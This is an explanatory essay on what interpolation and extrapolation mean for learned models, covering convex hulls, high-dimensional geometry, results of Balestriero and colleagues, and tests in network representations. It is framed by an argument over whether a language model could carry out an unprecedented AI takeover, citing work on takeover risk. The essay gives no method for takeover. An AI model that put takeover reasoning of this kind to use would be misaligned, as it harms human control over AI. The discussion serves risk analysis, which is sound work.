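# Interpolation, extrapolation and what counts as unprecedented for a learned model

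## What do interpolation and extrapolation mean for a learned model?

In mathematics, to interpolate is to estimate an unmeasured value from measurements on either side of it, and to extrapolate is to estimate a value beyond the last measurement. In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples, the training data, instead of following rules that somebody wrote. In that field, the two words have come to stand for a wider disagreement about whether such a program can do anything that its examples do not already contain. Much of the argument concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. The disagreement also matters for judging how much harm a model could do. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) considers the extreme case, in which a language model does something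 like taking over the world.

One reason for doubting that this could happen is that it never has. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument from lack of precedent runs roughly as follows:

1. A learned model has only habits: it repeats patterns from its training data or blends them.
2. A takeover (AI systems gaining control over humanity that people cannot reverse) has no precedent, and neither does an attack far larger than any on record. The training data therefore hold nothing from which to form the habit.
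3. Doing something without a habit for it takes counterfactual simulation, which means working out what would follow from actions that nobody has ever observed.
4. Learned models cannot do counterfactual simulation, or not well enough to succeed by it.
5. So a learned model could not carry out a takeover or a very large attack.

*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026), a paper on models that predict how physical systems behave, points out that two functions can agree on every case within the range of the data and still differ outside it, so more data from within that range cannot determine which is right. The paper also describes a way to get correct predictions outside the range. Suppose the designer knows how a quantity θ enters the system, say as θ·*g* + *h*, and the model has to learn *g* and *h*. If the model learns both correctly from ordinary cases, it will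 give the right answer for untried values of θ, as long as the system stays in states where *g* and *h* remain accurate. Whether a learned model can do counterfactual simulation therefore depends on how much structure of this kind it has.

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) predicts that language models that produce scientific data will fail catastrophically on any task outside the region their training examples span, and holds that further training only enlarges that region. The paper attributes a model's failure on one electronics experiment, a diode-clamped short circuit, to the task lying outside the region. The failure is consistent with the theory, but it could also have happened because the model had learned too little about diodes.

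Opponents mostly dispute the claim about precedent. They reply that nearly every input to a model is new in some respect. Hardly any long request repeats an earlier one word for word, yet models routinely answer such requests. If models failed whenever an input was new, they would be useless. The argument therefore needs a more exact definition of "unprecedented", and people usually look to geometry for one.

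### Points and hulls

A neural network, the kind of program behind all these models, computes with numbers, so every input must first become a list of numbers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the example of an image 28 pixels wide and 28 high, which becomes a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room, 784 numbers fix a point in a space of 784 dimensions, where the number of dimensions is just the length of the list. Nobody can picture such a space, but the same arithmetic still works for calculating the distance between two points or checking whether a point lies between others. Software also turns text into numbers, by cutting it into short pieces and replacing each piece with a list of numbers.

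The training data are then a cloud of points, and learning means finding a function that takes each point to the right output, such as "cat" or "not a cat". Freeborn explains that in the most common sort of network, this function consists of many flat pieces joined at their edges. It has a value everywhere, including where there were no training points. Far from the data, the outermost pieces continue in straight lines.

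A function can return a value for an input, but that is no reason to trust the value. In *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, a paper on "what if" questions in political science, King and Zeng (2007) describe a formula in which each extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's income. The same formula predicts that fifty extra years would add $50,000.

King and Zeng also show why it matters whether a question falls inside or outside the range of the data. Suppose the records cover countries that had one natural disaster in a year and countries that had three, and somebody wants to know how much foreign aid a country with two would receive. A reasonably smooth curve through the known values cannot move far from them in between, because if it bends away it has to bend back to reach the next one. For a country with four disasters, there is no known value further out to constrain the curve.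 King and Zeng fitted a straight line and a quadratic curve to the same simulated data, and the two were almost indistinguishable where the data lay and far apart elsewhere.

With one number per input, then, interpolation covers everything from the smallest training value to the largest. With two numbers per input the training points lie scattered in a plane, and the region that matters is their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. King and Zeng's picture is of nails in a cork board with a rubber band stretched around them. The general definition works in any number of dimensions. For training points *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ the hull is the set of all weighted averages

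λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + … + λₙ*x*ₙ, where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as predicting for an input inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolation as predicting for any other input. Both words have these meanings from here on unless a looser one is noted.

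In one exact sense, a case is unprecedented if it falls outside the hull of the data. King and Zeng considered two events that never happened, Canada becoming an autocracy in 1996 and Poland becoming one in 1990. The Canadian case fell outside the hull of their country data, but the Polish case fell inside it because the data included autocracies that resembled Poland in every other measured respect. An event that never happened can therefore have precedent in this sense. When King and Zeng switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, only 28.4 percent of the 5,814 cases stayed inside the hull.

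Whether a case falls inside the hull depends on which characteristics are measured. Recording one more characteristic of each country can move a case out of the hull but never into it. This is part of the reason why, as Balestriero and colleagues argue, inputs with more than about a hundred dimensions almost never fall inside.

Whether a prediction counts as interpolation also depends on how the input is encoded. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of neural networks, trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It handled other even numbers nearby but produced nonsense for odd ones, and Marcus took this as a failure beyond the training set. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so predicting for it is interpolation. In binary, with one dimension for each digit, the same prediction is extrapolation,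 because every even number ends in 0 and 7 ends in 1, so no average of even numbers can equal 7.

### Why a typical case can lie outside the hull

Machine-learning researchers more often ask where a new case came from. A case is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. *Into the danger zone* (2026) states this distinction with two probability measures, one for the training cases and one for the test cases. In a standard example, which appears in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), an image classifier failed to recognise cows on a beach because it had learned to rely on backgrounds such as grassy fields. Cows and beaches are both ordinary, but the pictures came from a different source, in which the link between animal and background had changed. Strictly, the terms describe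 sources, though people also call a single case out-of-distribution when the training source would hardly ever produce it.

A new point can be in-distribution and still lie outside the hull of the training data. Suppose the training points are scattered at random on a circle of radius 1. Their hull is a polygon with those points as its corners, and it touches the circle only there. A new point from the same source also lies on the circle, so, as the paper on risk extrapolation notes, it falls outside the hull with probability 1. The only exception is a new point that exactly matches a training point. More data shrinks the gap between the polygon and the circle but never closes it. With 100 evenly spaced training points, a new point lies at most about 0.0005 outside the polygon. Every new case from this source therefore requires extrapolation, but of the easiest kind, because there are training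 points close by on both sides.

The centre of the circle is the reverse case. It lies inside the hull unless all the training points fall on one half of the circle, which has a chance of about 1 in 26,000 for 20 random points. Yet the source never produces the centre, which is a full radius away from every training point. Suppose one rule gives *x*² + *y*² as the output at a point (*x*, *y*), and another always gives 1. The rules agree everywhere on the circle, but at the centre the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. No amount of data from the circle can show which rule is right, so a prediction at the centre is a guess even though it counts as interpolation. King and Zeng recognised that a point inside the hull can be in a large empty region. They expected this to be rare, but they also measured each question's distance from the data.

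Some authors avoid the mismatch by using "interpolation" more loosely. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) uses it for anything within the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of cases that the source can produce. In the circle example, this makes the new point interpolation and the centre extrapolation, the reverse of their labels under the hull definition. The paper on physical world models uses the word loosely in a different way, counting new combinations of familiar values as a test of interpolation and composition. Under the hull definition, such combinations can be extrapolation. If the training points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), then (1, 1) contains only familiar values but lies outside the triangle they form.

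It is more charitable to read the argument from lack of precedent as a claim about the support than about the hull. A takeover probably lies outside the hull of a model's training data, but so does an ordinary email written tomorrow. The claim about the support, that no source of training text could have produced a case of this kind, is stronger but also harder to check, because someone has to define "this kind".

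### Two other uses of "interpolation"

In learning theory, a model "interpolates" when it reproduces the outputs of all its training examples with zero error. Balestriero and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this with the geometric sense, which depends on where new points fall. A lookup table interpolates in the learning-theory sense, and so does a network that has memorised random labels. A model that fits its training data perfectly can still predict new cases well. Freeborn describes how error on new data often rises as a network grows to the size at which it first fits every training example, then falls as the network grows further. Modern networks can therefore interpolate in the learning-theory sense while nearly all their predictions are extrapolation in the geometric sense.

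The remaining use of "interpolation" is closer to an insult, meaning that the model only remixes. One good example followed an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, which Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini set 16 copies of the company's model Claude to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. He reports that for just under $20,000 they produced 100,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust, and that the resulting compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system. Carlini called it a clean-room implementation because the model had no internet access while it worked. Jeremy Howard, an early developer of language models, objected in an interview published that March. He said that existing compilers were in the training data many times over, and that converting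 them to Rust was "an interpolation between parts of the training data".

Howard had good grounds for saying that the compiler descended from older ones. Lattner (2026), who created one of those older compilers, found in his review *The Claude C Compiler* that Claude had in effect translated large parts of them. He saw nothing novel in the design, but he also called the result real progress. Both men were talking about ideas rather than a convex hull: each part of the design had a precedent, even though the whole text did not. Claude's use of the older compilers was not interpolation in the geometric sense, because averaging the numbers that encode two programs would almost certainly give gibberish. The claim about ideas may well be true, but it sets a much weaker limit than the word "interpolation" suggests. Howard himself allowed that the training data can be combined in so many ways that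 nobody yet knows how far the combinations reach.

How often do the inputs of real models fall outside the hull, and do the models perform worse on those inputs? If the hull is the wrong boundary, we need another way to decide how coarsely to describe a plan before calling it new. And can a model carry out a plan that is new only as a combination of familiar steps?

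## Does learning from high-dimensional inputs almost always extrapolate?

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that models almost always extrapolate when the data has more than about a hundred dimensions, even with as much training data as computers can realistically handle. They were arguing against the common belief in machine learning that algorithms do well when they interpolate and worse when they extrapolate. They say that the models people already use are extrapolating and, since some of those models outperform humans, that extrapolation is no sign that a model will do badly.

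They support their claim with a theorem about random points, simulations, and tests on images. Half of the theorem is false as they state it, but correcting it strengthens their conclusion for the case the theorem covers.

### The theorem and its source

Suppose we draw *N* training points and one new point independently and uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. The theorem sets a threshold at *N* = 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. As *d* grows, the chance that the new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points supposedly goes to 0 if *N* stays below the threshold and to 1 if *N* stays above it. In 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

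Balestriero and colleagues credit this theorem to Bárány and Füredi (1988), but in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* the two studied a different event. In that event, every random point is a corner of the convex hull, so no point lies inside the hull of the rest. This is nearly certain when the number of points is somewhat below 2^(*d*/2) and nearly impossible when it is somewhat above.

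A collection of random points can be large enough that at least one probably lies inside the hull of the rest, while any particular point almost certainly does not. Birthdays show the same difference. Among 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that some pair shares a birthday, but the chance that anyone shares one particular person's birthday is only about 6 percent.

*On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (Sidorov, 2018) gives two bounds. A given point lies in the convex hull of the other *N* − 1 with probability at most (*N* − 1)/2^*d*. Summing over all *N* points gives a bound of *N*(*N* − 1)/2^*d* on the probability that at least one point lies in the hull of the others. The first bound is informative until *N* reaches about 2^*d*, but the second only until about 2^(*d*/2).

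If the number of points is *N* = 2^(3*d*/4), which lies between the two, then *N* is above the theorem's threshold and the chance of interpolation should approach 1. But Sidorov's first bound puts that chance at no more than about 2^(−*d*/4), which approaches 0. The theorem is therefore wrong about what happens above its threshold, though it is correct that interpolation becomes vanishingly rare below it, which is the half that Balestriero and colleagues need.

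Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, calculated the average share of the ball that the hull of *N* random points fills, which is also the chance that a new random point lands inside the hull. If *N* = (*d*/2*x*)^(*d*/2) for some fixed number *x*, this share approaches e^(−*x*) as *d* grows. An even chance of interpolation requires *x* to be about 0.69, which in 100 dimensions gives more than 10^90 points. The formula describes a limit and is only a rough guide at *d* = 100, but 11 trillion points are clearly far too few.

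However, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the region. Bonnet and colleagues recall an older result for a cube, where the training points are random corners and their hull has to fill most of the interior. The number of points required grows only as about 1.21^*d*, which is roughly 240 million for 100 dimensions, and data sets of that size exist. This example shows that a high dimension alone does not rule out interpolation, though it is not a direct counterexample to Balestriero and colleagues because the new points come from a different source than the training points.

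### A proof for one new point

The bound for a single point has a short proof. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020) presents the geometry, and Sidorov credits the resulting bound on volume to Elekes.

Suppose the training points *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ lie anywhere in a ball of radius 1 around the origin. For each training point, draw a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to that point. The claim is that these smaller balls together cover the convex hull of the training points.

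To prove it, take any point *x* that lies outside all the small balls. Seen from a point outside a ball, the two ends of a diameter are always less than 90 degrees apart. (From a point on the surface they are exactly 90 degrees apart, which is Thales' theorem about the angle in a semicircle.) Write *x*·*y* for the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The condition on the angle then becomes

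*x*·*y*ᵢ < *x*·*x* for every training point *y*ᵢ.

Now take any weighted average of the training points, with weights λᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1. Its product with *x* is

*x*·(λ₁*y*₁ + … + λₙ*y*ₙ) = λ₁(*x*·*y*₁) + … + λₙ(*x*·*y*ₙ) < *x*·*x*.

If the average were *x* itself, the left side would equal *x*·*x*, and *x*·*x* would be smaller than itself. So no weighted average of the training points equals *x*, which means *x* lies outside the hull.

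Each small ball has a radius of at most 1/2, and halving the radius of a ball in *d* dimensions divides its volume by 2^*d*. The *N* small balls together therefore fill at most *N*/2^*d* of the big ball. So a new point drawn uniformly from the big ball falls in the hull with at most that probability.

With 50,000 training points, a common size for an image data set, the chance is at most 4.8 percent in 20 dimensions. In 30 dimensions it is at most 0.005 percent, and in 100 dimensions at most 4 in 10^26. Below 16 dimensions the bound exceeds 100 percent and gives no information.

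The proof assumes nothing about the training points except that they lie in the ball, so the bound holds however the 50,000 points are chosen. It does assume that the new point is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ball, which is not true of photographs, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. Gorban and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing some regions to be much more likely than others, by a factor that can even grow exponentially with the dimension if it grows slowly enough. Their condition still excludes distributions that put a large share of the probability in a region of tiny volume, and real images may well occupy such a region.

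The proof relies on the fact that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, the inner 90 percent of the radius contains less than 0.003 percent of the volume. A year before Balestriero and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* stated in an appendix that a model learning from data of high intrinsic dimension has to extrapolate to generalise at all, even when the new cases come from the same source as the training data. It credited this point to a 2009 textbook by Hastie and colleagues. Balestriero and colleagues dropped the condition about intrinsic dimension.

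### Why a low intrinsic dimension does not help

The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of independent factors along which the data vary. Photographs of one face might vary along only a few dozen factors, such as pose and lighting, even if each photograph has a million pixels. The intrinsic dimension alone does not determine how often new photographs fall inside the convex hull of the data.

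Balestriero and colleagues argue that whether a model extrapolates depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains all the data, rather than on the data's intrinsic dimension. For example, a coiled spring has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number is enough to say how far along the wire a point is. But no plane contains the whole coil, so the smallest flat space that contains it has dimension 3.

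Flatness matters because of how the hull is defined. For a new point to be a weighted average of training points, a single set of weights has to reproduce all its coordinates. Weights that work for the other coordinates also work for one that never changes or is a fixed sum of multiples of the others, but they can fail for one that depends on the others in a curved way. For example, the curve of points (*t*, *t*²) has an intrinsic dimension of 1. The average of its points at *t* = 1 and *t* = 3 is (2, 5), but the curve passes through (2, 4). As with training points on a circle, a new point on this curve never lies in the hull of the training points, however many there are.

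Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, point out another case that needs no simulation. If there are fewer training points than dimensions, they all lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the full space. A new point that varies freely in every dimension will almost surely fall outside that subspace, and therefore outside the convex hull it contains.

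For less clear-cut cases, Balestriero and colleagues ran simulations with 500,000 trials. When the data filled only a flat four-dimensional space, adding dimensions around it did not change the number of training points required. When the data varied in all *d* dimensions, following a bell curve in each, the number rose exponentially with *d*. They also tested a curve that they describe as walking around a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three). They report that the number also rose exponentially in this case, even though the curve's intrinsic dimension was always 1.

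This last result needs some caution, because a simple calculation gives a different answer if the walk follows the straight edges of the simplex. A new point on an edge lies in the hull whenever the same edge has training points on both sides of it. If the edge has 20 training points, the new point has a 2 in 21 chance of being the first or last of the 21, so it lies between two others about 90 percent of the time. In 100 dimensions, a walk past all the corners has 101 edges, so about 2,000 training points would be enough. The number required then grows in proportion to *d*, not exponentially.

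Whether that calculation applies to their curve depends on the curve's shape between the corners. If it bends all the way, like (*t*, *t*²), any number of training points may be too few. A low intrinsic dimension therefore neither guarantees nor rules out interpolation, and the flat dimension alone does not determine whether it happens. The claim that interpolation almost never happens above 100 dimensions, whatever the intrinsic dimension, is best read as a generalisation about the data people actually use.

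### Tests on images

Balestriero and colleagues measured what share of test images, which play no part in training, fell inside the hull of the training images in three standard collections of real images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, with 784 numbers per image. CIFAR contains small colour photographs, with 3,072 numbers each, and ImageNet contains larger photographs, with 150,528 each.

The experiments started with only a few numbers per image and worked up to 147. One version used a growing patch from the centre of each image, and the other blurred the whole image and shrank it to the required size. In both, the share of test images inside the training set's convex hull fell roughly exponentially as the number of dimensions rose, and became negligible long before the images reached full size. Those 147 numbers are 19 percent of an MNIST image, 5 percent of a CIFAR image and about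 0.1 percent of an ImageNet image.

The fall was steeper in some of the three datasets than in others. Balestriero and colleagues attribute this to differences in flat dimension, which for the same number of pixels was highest in MNIST and lowest in ImageNet. A small patch from the middle of a large photograph is often nearly uniform, which means many of its pixels add little to the flat dimension.

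They also ran the test on processed images. ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, turns each image into a list of 512 numbers before classifying it. They took lists from a trained copy of the network, an untrained copy with random settings, and a random projection, which mixes the pixels at random. From each list they kept 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen numbers. The table gives the average percentage of test images inside the hull.

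| Images | Processing | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random projection | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST | Untrained network | 94 | 21 | 0 |
| MNIST | Trained network | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | Random projection | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| CIFAR | Untrained network | 88 | 23 | 0 |
| CIFAR | Trained network | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Random projection | 81 | 48 | 22 |
| ImageNet | Untrained network | 91 | 30 | 3 |
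| ImageNet | Trained network | 90 | 26 | 1 |

With 10 numbers, most test images were inside the hull, and with 30, most were outside. Using all 512 could not raise the percentages, since adding numbers never brings a point into the hull. Some of the averages are uncertain because they depend heavily on which numbers were randomly chosen. The 14 percent for MNIST, for example, has a margin of 12 points either way. ImageNet had about a million training images, compared with 50,000 for the other two, yet only 1 percent of its test images were inside the hull with 30 numbers from the trained network. People who hold that a trained network works in a space of few dimensions can still object that choosing randomly from the 512 numbers is not the right way to find that space.

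Two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data can make extrapolation look like interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues took all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the convex hull of the others, and plotted them in two dimensions with eight popular visualization methods. All eight methods placed some corners inside the hull of the others. A plot in which new cases seem to be surrounded by old ones is therefore no evidence that a model is interpolating.

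Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, examined how far whole images fall outside the convex hull of the training set. A point is outside the hull exactly when some flat boundary separates it from all the training data. Yousefzadeh found such a boundary for every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

None of the CIFAR-10 test images was very far outside the hull, though. The farthest was about 3,500 units away, where a unit is one step of brightness in one pixel. The hull was 13,621 units across at its widest, and two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. So even the farthest test image was closer to the hull than two training images typically are to each other. The point on the hull nearest to a test image was usually a blend of a small number of training images, 26 in one example.

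Yousefzadeh then shuffled the pixels of all the images at random. The shuffled test images were still outside the hull of the shuffled training images, but much farther away. Ordinary test images are close to the hull because they share a lot of structure with the training images. He calls the extrapolation moderate but does not dismiss it as noise, because moving a test image onto the hull visibly changed the object in it. He also warns that distance in pixel space can mislead, since changing the background behind a cat moves the image a long way even though the cat is the same.

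### Success and failure outside the hull

If nearly every input lies outside the hull, being outside cannot explain why a model handles some inputs well and others badly. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST was tested on printed digits, ten images of each. It did fairly well on 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 and poorly on 6, 7 and 9. The handwritten test images of MNIST all lie outside the hull, so the printed ones almost certainly do too. Accuracy was higher for digits that were more similar to the training images, where two images count as similar if adjusting the network for one also changes its output for the other.

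Knowing how far an input is from a hull can be more informative than knowing only whether it is inside. Yousefzadeh mentions earlier work with Huang that reduced each MNIST image to 100 numbers and measured its distance from the hull of each digit's training images. Those distances were enough to identify the digit in more than 98.5 percent of the test images.

With fewer dimensions, some test cases fall inside the hull, so performance inside and outside it can be compared directly. Barbiero and colleagues did this for three standard learning methods on 109 data sets, which had between 2 and 3,758 measurements per case. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a method is right when it assigns a label and what share of the cases with that label it finds. The best method, a random forest, averaged 0.88 on test cases inside the hull and 0.82 on those outside. The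 averages for the other two fell from 0.85 to 0.76 and from 0.82 to 0.78.

Barbiero and colleagues take this to show that the hull plays a key role. The effect is real but modest, and part of it may arise because cases outside the hull also tend to be farther from any training case. The researchers note that a point just outside the hull can be easier to predict than a point inside it where data are sparse. They also found that test scores were almost unrelated to the number of dimensions, apart from a moderate decline for one method. A larger share of test cases falls outside the hull as dimensions are added, so scores should fall too if being outside made predictions much worse.

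Some researchers have abandoned the hull for this purpose. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), which concerns models that predict the behaviour of atoms, rejects it as impractical because it would mark most points in a high-dimensional space as out-of-distribution. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) uses the terms more loosely, with "interpolation" for predictions where training data are dense and "extrapolation" for predictions far from any training data. Performance often degrades quickly far from the data, according to the paper. Balestriero and colleagues' result does not remove that danger, because it concerns the hull and not the distance from the data.

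Balestriero and colleagues concluded only that the field needs geometric definitions that track performance better. Others have extended the result to the language models behind chatbots. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025), for instance, applies the original paper's phrase "always amounts to extrapolation" to these models, although all the real data in that paper's tests were images.

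For text, the result holds almost trivially. The simplest encoding gives each position in a text one number for every word in the vocabulary, with 1 for the word that appears there and 0 for all the others. Every text is then a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and a corner is never a weighted average of other corners. Any text that is not an exact copy of a training text therefore lies outside the hull, however much training data there is, even if it is a memorised poem with one word changed.

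This result refutes the argument from lack of precedent when "unprecedented" means outside the hull. But it doesn't support the opposite view, that a model could carry out a strategy nobody has tried, because the theorem is only about where points fall, not about any model. A program that stored its training examples and answered everything else at random would also receive inputs outside the hull almost every time.

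The success of real models on such inputs is better evidence, but it mostly involves new cases of a familiar kind. Yousefzadeh distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training data from extrapolation beyond it, and claims only the first for image networks. Nobody expects a network that has learned to recognise shoes to find tumours in liver scans, and one trained on CIFAR-10 may label a handwritten digit as a cat with high confidence. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a language model that can produce the altered poem to be able to produce a workable plan for a takeover.

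## Does the result hold in the model's own representation?

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list, called a representation of the input. The network classifies an image from the last of these lists rather than from its raw pixels. If new images fell between training images in that last representation, the network would be interpolating when it classified them, even if their pixels did not fall between those of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues expected this objection and tested representations as well. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that a long representation can still be the wrong place to test for interpolation.

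His simplest example has two artificial neurons that respond to a single quantity, such as the position of a dot on a track. Each neuron has a preferred position, and its response falls off on both sides in a bell curve. Suppose the preferred positions are 0 and 1, and a neuron's response at distance *r* from its preferred position is e^(−*r*²). The training examples are dots at 0 and 1, so a new dot anywhere between them lies inside the hull.

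As pairs of responses, the training examples are (1, 0.37) and (0.37, 1), and their hull is the straight line between those points. Everywhere on that line, the two responses add up to 1.37. A new dot at 0.5 becomes (0.78, 0.78), which adds up to 1.56, so it lies off the line, as does every other position between 0 and 1. As with Marcus's even numbers in binary, whether a case counts as interpolation or extrapolation depends on the notation.

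### Recovering the smaller space

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which few quantities underlie the long list of numbers, so Bonnasse-Gahot had to recover them. He trained networks of two standard designs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 numbers in the last layer before the decision. He then froze each network and trained an autoencoder on those lists of 128 numbers. An autoencoder is a second network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct it. He tried middle layers of 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers.

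To find out how much information the compression had lost, he put the rebuilt lists back into the original network and measured its accuracy on test images. If accuracy stayed the same, the few numbers in the middle held everything the classification used. On artificial data whose intrinsic dimension he had set, accuracy returned to normal when the number of values in the middle matched that dimension.

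On the real images, eight numbers were enough to match the original network, and in some cases four. The more accurate networks needed fewer. With up to eight numbers, almost all test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with 16, about half did.

This result is partly due to the small number of dimensions, which makes interpolation common whether or not the network is any good. It is more informative that so few dimensions were enough, but that may be partly due to the task, because the last layer of a ten-class classifier only has to keep what separates the ten classes. A language model has to choose among many thousands of possible next words or word pieces, so training is less likely to compress its representation that far.

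Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, had reached the opposite result. They used all 64 numbers in the last hidden layer of an image network, without looking for a lower-dimensional space underlying them, and found that every test image fell outside the hull. The table compares the three studies.

| Study | Numbers describing each image | Test images inside the hull |
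|---|---|---|
| Balestriero and colleagues | 10 of 512, chosen at random | 90 to 95 percent |
| Balestriero and colleagues | 30 of 512, chosen at random | 0 to 14 percent |
| Yousefzadeh and Mollick | All 64 | None |
| Bonnasse-Gahot | 2 to 8, from an autoencoder | Almost all |
| Bonnasse-Gahot | 16, from an autoencoder | About half |

These measurements are compatible because an autoencoder can flatten a curved surface, while selecting coordinates from a vector cannot. The two sides disagree about which coordinates to use when deciding whether a point is interpolated, and both have reasonable arguments.

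One argument for using the raw list is that a classifier's last step is a weighted sum. If a new image's list is a weighted average of training lists, its score for each class is the same weighted average of the training images' scores. Being inside the hull of the training lists therefore limits the answers the network can give, but most test images are outside it. The autoencoder's smaller space offers no such guarantee, because the mapping back to the 128 numbers is nonlinear. Its advantage is that it leaves out combinations of numbers that the network never produces. However, one can rewrite a network's internal state in new coordinates without changing any of its answers, so hull membership alone cannot explain why an answer is right or wrong.

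### Distance from known examples

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor than hull membership of whether the network was right. The main exceptions were the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway. With 16 numbers, about half the test images were outside the hull, so he could compare the two groups. Images inside the hull also tended to be closer to some training image, so he fitted a statistical model that included both factors. In this model, the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across networks and data sets. As Barbiero and colleagues had noted, a case just outside the hull can be easier than one inside it but far from any training example.

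He took this as confirmation that networks interpolate. But by this point he was using "interpolate" to mean staying close to known examples, a looser sense than the hull definition he started with.

An experiment by Yousefzadeh and Mollick also counts against the hull as a test of reliability. They moved every CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point on the hull of the training images, which by definition turned extrapolation into interpolation. The network's accuracy fell from above 90 percent to 33 percent. The moved images looked vague and gave the network less information, and people would have struggled to classify them too. Still, if being in the hull were what made predictions reliable, the move should have helped.

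Distance depends on the space in which it is measured, and here the model's own representation is a better choice than the raw input. Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that the images farthest from the hull in pixel space were mostly dominated by black or white. The images farthest away in a network's last layer resembled little in the training set, which is closer to what people mean by new.

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) agrees that nearness to a densely sampled region matters, and adds that models often fail badly on inputs that lie off the curved surface containing their training data. On this view, any useful notion of interpolation might have to follow the surface's curve.

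Distance from the training data can also mislead, because a model that has found the right rule can apply it anywhere. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) discusses the function |*x*|, which has a single corner at 0. If the training range includes the corner, a network built from straight pieces recovers the function and extrapolates with essentially no error. The researchers also tested a wave pattern. Given the right kind of rule, the training data determined the answers to 56.3 percent of the distant questions, but distance measures rated those same questions as the most uncertain.

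### Disagreement between models

A more recent proposal asks what the data leave open. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* starts from a class of models, such as all the settings of one network design. Consider every pair of models *P* and *Q* in the class that give identical predictions on all the training texts. The extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ is

*U*(δ) = the largest difference between *P*(next word | *x*) and *Q*(next word | *x*),

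taken over all such pairs and over all texts *x* within distance δ of the training texts. The difference runs from 0, when the two models assign the same probabilities, to 1, when they never allow the same next word. *U*(0) is always 0, and *U* can only grow as δ grows. If it stays at 0 however far one goes, the training data settle everything.

If the class contains only straight lines, two data points determine the line, however far it extends from them. If the class also contains parabolas, many curves fit both points but give different values elsewhere, as King and Zeng's line and quadratic curve do. On this definition, a case is too new when the data allow several answers to it. The sceptic's worry about takeover can fairly be restated as the worry that many models could fit everything in the record and still give different predictions about what would happen next.

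The definition has three weaknesses. First, the functions in a class can agree and still be wrong. For example, all the straight lines agree but are wrong if the real relationship is a parabola. Second, the answer depends heavily on the class, since a class flexible enough to contain every function has maximal uncertainty at the first unseen text. Third, nobody can search through every setting of a large network, so in practice researchers train several networks and compare them, which can miss the disagreements that matter. Rocha and colleagues found that such groups of networks were confident and wrong on the distant questions in their wave experiment.

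As a remedy, the perturbation paper proposes scrambling each text slightly, for example by inserting synonyms, before the model predicts the next word. It proves that the uncertainty drops to 0 if every unseen text gets scrambled in the same way as some training text. But the model then treats the two texts as the same, which is right only if the difference between them doesn't matter. One of the paper's suggested distances counts the positions at which two texts differ, so replacing "before" with "after" is a change of one, even though it could reverse the order of a plan.

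### What networks do far from their data

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift toward a constant close to the best single answer it could give without seeing the input. With ten equally common classes, for instance, that answer is a 10 percent chance for each.

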